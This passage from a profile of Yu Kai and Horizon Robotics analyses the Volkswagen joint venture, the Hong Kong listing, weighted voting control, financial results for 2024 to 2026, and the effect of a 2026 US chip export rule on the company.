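The loan was larger and more complicated. CARIAD paid Horizon US$800 million, but the amount Horizon owed was US$925 million, on which interest ran at 2.67% a year for two years and 5.67% for the third. By the due date of 7 December 2026 the debt would come to:

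925 × (1 + 2 × 0.0267 + 0.0567) ≈ US$1,027 million

Under the terms in force at the listing, the debt would convert into shares at the listing price of HK$3.99, but only until CARIAD owned 9.9% of Horizon. About US$582 million would convert, and Horizon would have to repay the other US$445 million, more than 40% of the loan, in cash unless both sides agreed to lift the limit. Horizon itself received US$1 billion from the deal, partly for shares and partly as a loan, although Baillie Gifford describes it as a US$2 billion investment in Horizon.

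CARIZON also pays Horizon licence fees and royalties to use its algorithms and software. From 2027, CARIZON can replace the royalties with a single payment. The licence applies only in mainland China and has no end date, though Horizon can terminate it for a serious and intentional breach. Horizon keeps ownership of the technology and may license it to others. CARIZON may copy and modify what it receives and owns its improvements, but it has to keep the source code in mainland China and can pass the technology on only within narrow limits.

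Largely because of these licences, Horizon Robotics' revenue rose 71%, from RMB905.7 million in 2022 to RMB1,551.6 million in 2023. CARIZON accounted for RMB627.3 million of the 2023 total, or 40.4%, even though it had existed only since 20 November. Without CARIZON, revenue would have been about RMB924 million, up only 2% from 2022. Horizon could record the revenue so quickly because accounting rules let it count a licence fee when the customer gains the use of the technology.

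Horizon partly owned its largest customer, CARIZON, which had no revenue up to June 2024 and lost at least RMB600 million. CARIZON's payments to Horizon therefore had to come from its owners' capital or from borrowing. By June 2024, Horizon had put RMB1,351 million into CARIZON and recorded RMB979 million in revenue from it. Volkswagen was committed to 60% of the capital, so Horizon was not simply paying itself, and the revenue figures exclude unrealised profits on the transactions. But the 2023 revenue is much better evidence of Volkswagen's interest in the technology than of drivers buying cars equipped with it.

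Horizon answered that CARIZON's contribution was "not one-off in nature". It expected to license more technology to the venture, and CARIZON had agreed to buy its processing hardware only from Horizon, provided the products met certain standards. Volkswagen had also chosen CARIZON's system for a car planned for production in 2025. Horizon conceded that future income would depend on the progress of these projects and on car sales. The figures for the first half of 2024 are more reassuring than this argument. CARIZON still supplied 37.6% of revenue, but the remaining RMB583 million was 57% more than Horizon's entire revenue in the first half of 2023, before the venture existed.

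### The listing

Horizon first planned to list in the United States and raise as much as US$1 billion. In October 2021 Bloomberg reported that it was considering Hong Kong instead, while the Chinese government was tightening its scrutiny of foreign listings. Horizon applied to the Hong Kong exchange in March 2024 and published its prospectus on 16 October.

Horizon was still making large losses. It reported a loss of RMB6.74 billion for 2023, but about RMB4.76 billion of that came mainly from a rise in the value of the preferred shares that earlier investors held. Accounting rules treated these shares as debt, so Horizon's reported debt grew as the company became more valuable. This effect would end at the listing, when the preferred shares would become ordinary ones. The operating loss of RMB2.03 billion is a better guide to how the business was doing.

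Horizon offered 1,355,106,600 new shares, about a tenth of the enlarged company, for HK$3.73 to HK$3.99 each. It set the final price at the top of the range and raised about HK$5.4 billion, or US$696 million, before costs. The cornerstone investors, who agree to buy shares before an offering opens, included Alibaba and Baidu, which Yu had left to start his hardware business. Bloomberg also reported purchases by Baillie Gifford, already a shareholder, and Norges, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Yu kept 13.3% of the shares and, through weighted voting rights, a majority of the votes.

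The listing price of about US$0.51 a share valued Horizon at about US$6.7 billion, below the US$8.7 billion implied by Volkswagen's purchase. Volkswagen's subsidiary CARIAD had paid about US$0.74 a share, so its US$200 million stake was worth roughly US$139 million at the listing price. The earliest investors had paid less than two cents a share in 2015. Trading began on 24 October 2024.

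## Yu Kai's present role, honours and public positions

Yu is still Horizon's chairman and chief executive, and one of four executive directors on a board of twelve. According to Horizon Robotics' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), he also sits on the directors' pay and nomination committees, both of which have independent chairs. Only independent directors sit on the audit and corporate governance committees. Of his co-founders, Huang Chang remains an executive director, while Tao Feiwen left the board on 27 August 2025.

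### How he controls the votes

Horizon has two classes of shares. The Class B shares that trade in Hong Kong carry one vote each, and Class A shares carry ten, the most the exchange allows. Yu had 13.3% of all shares at the listing. If he had been the only holder of Class A shares, his share of the votes would have been:

(10 × 13.3) ÷ (10 × 13.3 + 86.7) ≈ 60.5%

Any Class A shares held by others lower this figure, but he still had a majority of the votes. By the same arithmetic, a sole Class A holder keeps that majority with as little as 9.1% of the shares. Horizon sold more shares in June and October 2025, so Yu's percentage has probably fallen since the listing.

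Under the exchange's rules, Yu's extra votes do not count on changes to the company's constitution or to the rights of a share class, on appointing or removing independent directors and auditors, or on winding the company up voluntarily. Each share has one vote on these matters, so outside shareholders hold most of the votes. On most other matters, including the election of ordinary directors, Yu's majority lets him decide alone. His extra votes lapse if he leaves the board or transfers the shares.

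### Results from 2024 to 2026

| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,384 | 3,758 | 2,055 |
| of which processors and systems for cars | 664 | 1,622 | 926 |
| of which licences and services for cars | 1,647 | 1,935 | 1,129 |
| Research and development | 3,156 | 5,154 | 2,755 |
| Operating loss | 2,144 | 3,339 | 1,672 |
| Reported profit or loss | +2,347 | −10,469 | +3,784 |
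| Adjusted net loss | 1,681 | 2,812 | 1,671 |

Horizon's reported result went from a profit to a very large loss and back to a profit, while its operations lost money throughout. Most of the swing came from debts that could be converted into shares. In 2025 the main one was the loan from Volkswagen's subsidiary CARIAD. When Horizon's share price rises, the company has to record a loss on the loan, as it once did on its preferred shares, although the loss involves no payment.

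To get from the reported loss for 2025 to the adjusted one, Horizon adds back RMB6,664 million for these changes in value, RMB993 million for pay in shares and RMB0.7 million for the cost of raising capital:

−10,469.4 + 6,664.1 + 992.8 + 0.7 = −2,811.8

The same method turns the 2024 profit into a loss of RMB1,681 million. It removes a gain of RMB4,677 million, which arose because Horizon had valued its preferred shares on the assumption of a higher listing price than it got, and adds back share-based pay and capital-raising costs. The adjusted figures are the better guide to the business, but they make it look somewhat better than it is, because paying employees in shares uses no cash but reduces the other shareholders' stakes in the company.

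The profit in the first half of 2026 had similar causes. National Business Daily's (每经网) *地平线上半年净利润扭亏* (2026) attributes it to a gain of RMB5.241 billion on the CARIAD loan and a one-off gain from D-Robotics, Horizon's business in processors for robots. Horizon had let its stake in D-Robotics shrink until it lost control, and so stopped including the company in its accounts. The D-Robotics gain was about RMB2.78 billion, according to Huxiu's (虎嗅) *高市占率下，地平线盈利拐点何时到来？* (2026), which criticises Horizon for disclosing the loss of control only in a footnote to its results.

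As a share of revenue, the operating loss fell slightly, from 89% in 2025 to 81% in the first half of 2026. Research and development still cost a third more than the company's revenue.

Horizon shipped 4.01 million Journey processors in 2025, 38.8% more than in 2024. Product revenue per processor shipped rose from about RMB230 to about RMB405 because many more customers bought versions capable of navigate on autopilot (NOA), which made up 45% of shipments and over 80% of product revenue. In the first half of 2026, shipments grew 12.1% to 2.218 million and product revenue grew 14.8%, so revenue per processor rose only about 2%. Growth was much slower than in 2025, but Chinese retail car sales fell 20.2% over the same months, according to JRJ's (金融界) *地平线年中业绩会* (2026). Total production of Journey processors had passed 15 million by 1 December, according to Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics' Yu Kai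 Responds to BIS New Rules* (2026).

### HSD on the road

Horizon SuperDrive (HSD), which was still in testing when the company listed, entered mass production in November 2025 in cars costing around RMB150,000. It uses an end-to-end design, in which one network takes in the sensor data and produces the car's path, so training can adjust every stage at once. Older driving systems use one program to identify cars and lanes and another to plan a path around them, with a hand-designed interface between the two. The Toronto network of 2012 had made much the same move to end-to-end training in image recognition.

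Horizon delivered more than 22,000 units in just over a month. Among car models sold with and without HSD, the more expensive version with HSD made up 83% of sales. The company takes this as proof that HSD decides which car people buy. It is some evidence of that, but buyers may also have wanted other equipment that came with the more expensive version. A better sign is that HSD drove 41% of the distance its users travelled over the 2026 Chinese New Year holiday, though this figure doesn't show how often drivers had to take over. Horizon says version 2.0 had a markedly better takeover rate than its rivals in a test by a large electric-car maker, but JRJ's account of the briefing doesn't include the rate or the carmaker's name.

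Horizon's lead is clearest in basic assisted driving, such as emergency braking and lane keeping, where its share among Chinese brands was 47.7% in 2025 and passed 50% in the first half of 2026. In highway and city NOA, it had 14.4% in 2025. The annual report places Horizon in a "top tier" with a Chinese technology company at 15.2% and an American one, and the three held 89% of the market together. That leaves about 59% for the American company, presumably Nvidia, or four times Horizon's share. Since then, Horizon's share of processors in city NOA alone has risen from 17.9% to 22.8%, putting it second.

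Driverless cars are further off. In its annual report, published in April 2026, Horizon said it aimed to start robotaxi trials with partners in the third quarter. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reported in *地平线机器人 2026 年上半年归母净利润 37.84 亿元，同比扭亏为盈* that by the half-year results the target had become some time in 2026. It is not clear whether the trials have begun.

### The American rule on chip production

Horizon designs its processors but relies on other companies' factories to make them. On 19 November 2026 a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this outsourcing harder. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals mostly with Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but the part that affects Horizon covers factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

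Since January 2025 BIS had presumed that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below was a restricted data-centre chip. (The number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.) The Economic Observer's (经济观察报) *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) describes three ways a Chinese designer could overcome the presumption. It could ask BIS to classify the chip in advance, or the factory or an approved packaging company could certify that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The new rule closed both certification routes to designers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. These designers now need a classification from BIS, or the factory needs a licence.

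NetEase's (网易) *地平线硬扛BIS新规* (2026), a critical article of 5 December, lists which of Horizon's processors the new BIS rule covers. The 28-nanometre Journey 2 is unaffected. The 16-nanometre Journey 3 and Journey 5 fall just within the rule, and the 7-nanometre Journey 6 range is also covered. Samsung had by then told some Chinese customers that it would pause deliveries while it applied for licences, according to Caixin's (财新) *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026).

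Yu replied on 1 December in a post on the social network Weibo, which Yang (2026) quotes in *地平线创始人余凯回应 BIS 新规影响*. Yu wrote that stocks of some chips would last four months and stocks of others six months, and that some chips were still shipping. He said some applications to BIS had reached the last step and others were under way. He expected BIS to approve them all within one to three months, as a formality, because Horizon's chips were far below the data-centre chips that BIS meant to restrict.

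The last claim can be checked. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) scores a chip by multiplying its peak TOPS by the number of bits in each value it processes. The restricted category covers chips that score 4,800 or more. It also covers those that score at least 1,600 if the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres is 5.92 or more. Car processors usually work with 8-bit values, so the Journey 6P, the most powerful in the range at 560 TOPS, scores:

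560 × 8 = 4,480

This is 7% below the first limit. The chip would escape the second only if it were larger than about 757 square millimetres, close to the largest that a factory can print. What probably saves it is an exemption for chips that score under 4,800 and that nobody designed or marketed for data centres. (If the 560 TOPS includes a common shortcut, skipping multiplications by zero, the score would be lower, since BIS does not count it.)

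Yu's claim is therefore right for most of his products. Journey 5, for example, scores 1,024, compared with about 15,800 for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. But "far below" is wrong for the Journey 6P, the chip HSD depends on. Its successor, Journey 7, would lose the exemption at 600 TOPS, and Horizon intends it to be more powerful than Journey 6. The company plans to send the finished design to a factory early in the second quarter of 2027.

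His timetable is less certain than his expectation of approval. Black Sesame, a Chinese rival, announced that BIS had cleared its A2000 driving chip for sale worldwide without a licence, according to ITBear's *黑芝麻智能称华山A2000获BIS裁定 全球销售无需申请许可* (2026). That supports Yu's view that BIS will let car chips through. However, Black Sesame spent 11 months answering BIS's technical questions, according to NetEase's article. A product director at a Shenzhen semiconductor company told the Economic Observer that ordinary car chips would probably get approval, but that nobody could predict how long it would take with so many applications arriving at once.

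Approval within three months might not prevent a gap either. Advanced chips typically take about three months to make, not counting packaging and testing. A four-month stock would run out at the beginning of April 2027. If a factory could start only after an approval at the beginning of March, new chips would arrive in June at the earliest. Horizon would avoid this gap if its approvals came sooner or if the factory already had partly finished chips.

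### From selling chips to licensing designs

In the second half of his post, Yu wrote that for three years he had been moving Horizon away from the "Wintel" model he had set out in 2015 and towards "ARM + Android". ARM licenses processor designs to companies that make their own chips, and Google lets phone makers build on its Android software. Customers would likewise develop their own chips from Horizon's designs and order them from TSMC, Samsung or a Chinese factory. Yu said some customers' chips of this kind were still shipping.

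Licensing is a limited answer to the BIS rule and would help most with customers based outside China. The rule depends on where a chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based, so a Chinese carmaker that takes a Horizon design to TSMC faces the same presumption as Horizon. Chinese factories avoid this problem but have little spare capacity. SMIC, the largest, was running at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and an analyst told the Economic Observer that Chinese factories had already allocated nearly all of their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. Moving a design to a new factory also takes months.

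It may still be good business, since licences and services had a gross margin of 90.4% in the first half of 2026, compared with about 36% for processors and systems. But their share of revenue has not risen steadily. It was 62% in 2023, 69% in 2024, 51% in 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026. Revenue from licences and services grew every year, but their share fell in 2025 because Horizon sold so many more processors.

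Licensing also has a poor precedent in China. The chip designer Cambricon earned nearly all its revenue in 2017 and 2018 by licensing designs, mostly to Huawei's chip subsidiary. Huawei then developed its own designs, and Cambricon's licensing revenue fell by about 41% in 2019. ARM announced in March 2026 that it would start selling chips, and it aims to earn more from them than from licences by its 2031 financial year.

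Two of Horizon's large customers are already designing their own processors. Li Auto had put more than 210,000 of its M100 chips into cars by late November 2026, and its chip subsidiary is looking for outside customers. BYD plans to introduce its Xuanji A3 in 2027, and Horizon's shares fell by more than 7% the day after BYD announced the chip. Yu has argued that designing a chip pays only for carmakers that sell several million cars a year. BYD sells that many, but Li Auto sells far fewer and designed its own chip anyway. Its search for outside customers suggests that it needs more volume, so Yu may still be right about the cost.

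### Public positions and honours

Yu's recent public statements are mostly about competition and how long it will take to make money. At the half-year results on 31 August 2026, he argued that the price war among Chinese carmakers favours Horizon, according to the headline of Sina's (新浪) *地平线半年报* (2026). This is plausible because Horizon supplies cheap processors and carmakers under pressure look for cheaper parts, but Horizon has had to cut prices too. It gave this as one reason its gross margin on processors and systems fell from 46.4% in 2024 to 34.5% in 2025.

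The next day Caixin's *上半年地平线亏损同比扩大 创始人称力争2028年实现盈亏平衡* (2026) reported that he aims to break even in 2028. He called assisted driving a long-cycle industry and promised to keep up "saturation" spending on research. To break even at the cost levels of the first half of 2026, Horizon would need annual revenue of about RMB9.2 billion, or 2.2 times its current rate. This estimate uses a gross margin of 66% and operating costs, less other income, of about RMB6.1 billion a year. Horizon would need still more revenue if these costs kept growing, as they did by 23.3% in the first half of 2026.

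Yu's record suggests caution about his forecasts for self-driving cars. Level 3 cars arrived in China later than he expected, which was by about 2022, and the robotaxi trials have been delayed past their first target date. He does not appear to have made any substantial public statement about general AI and its risks.

Few of Yu's honours are confirmed by the bodies that awarded them. The exception is the 2010 ImageNet win, which appears in the organisers' results. His biographies are the source for the three Baidu awards and for a runner-up prize at the 2013 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It is unclear which paper earned the ICML prize.
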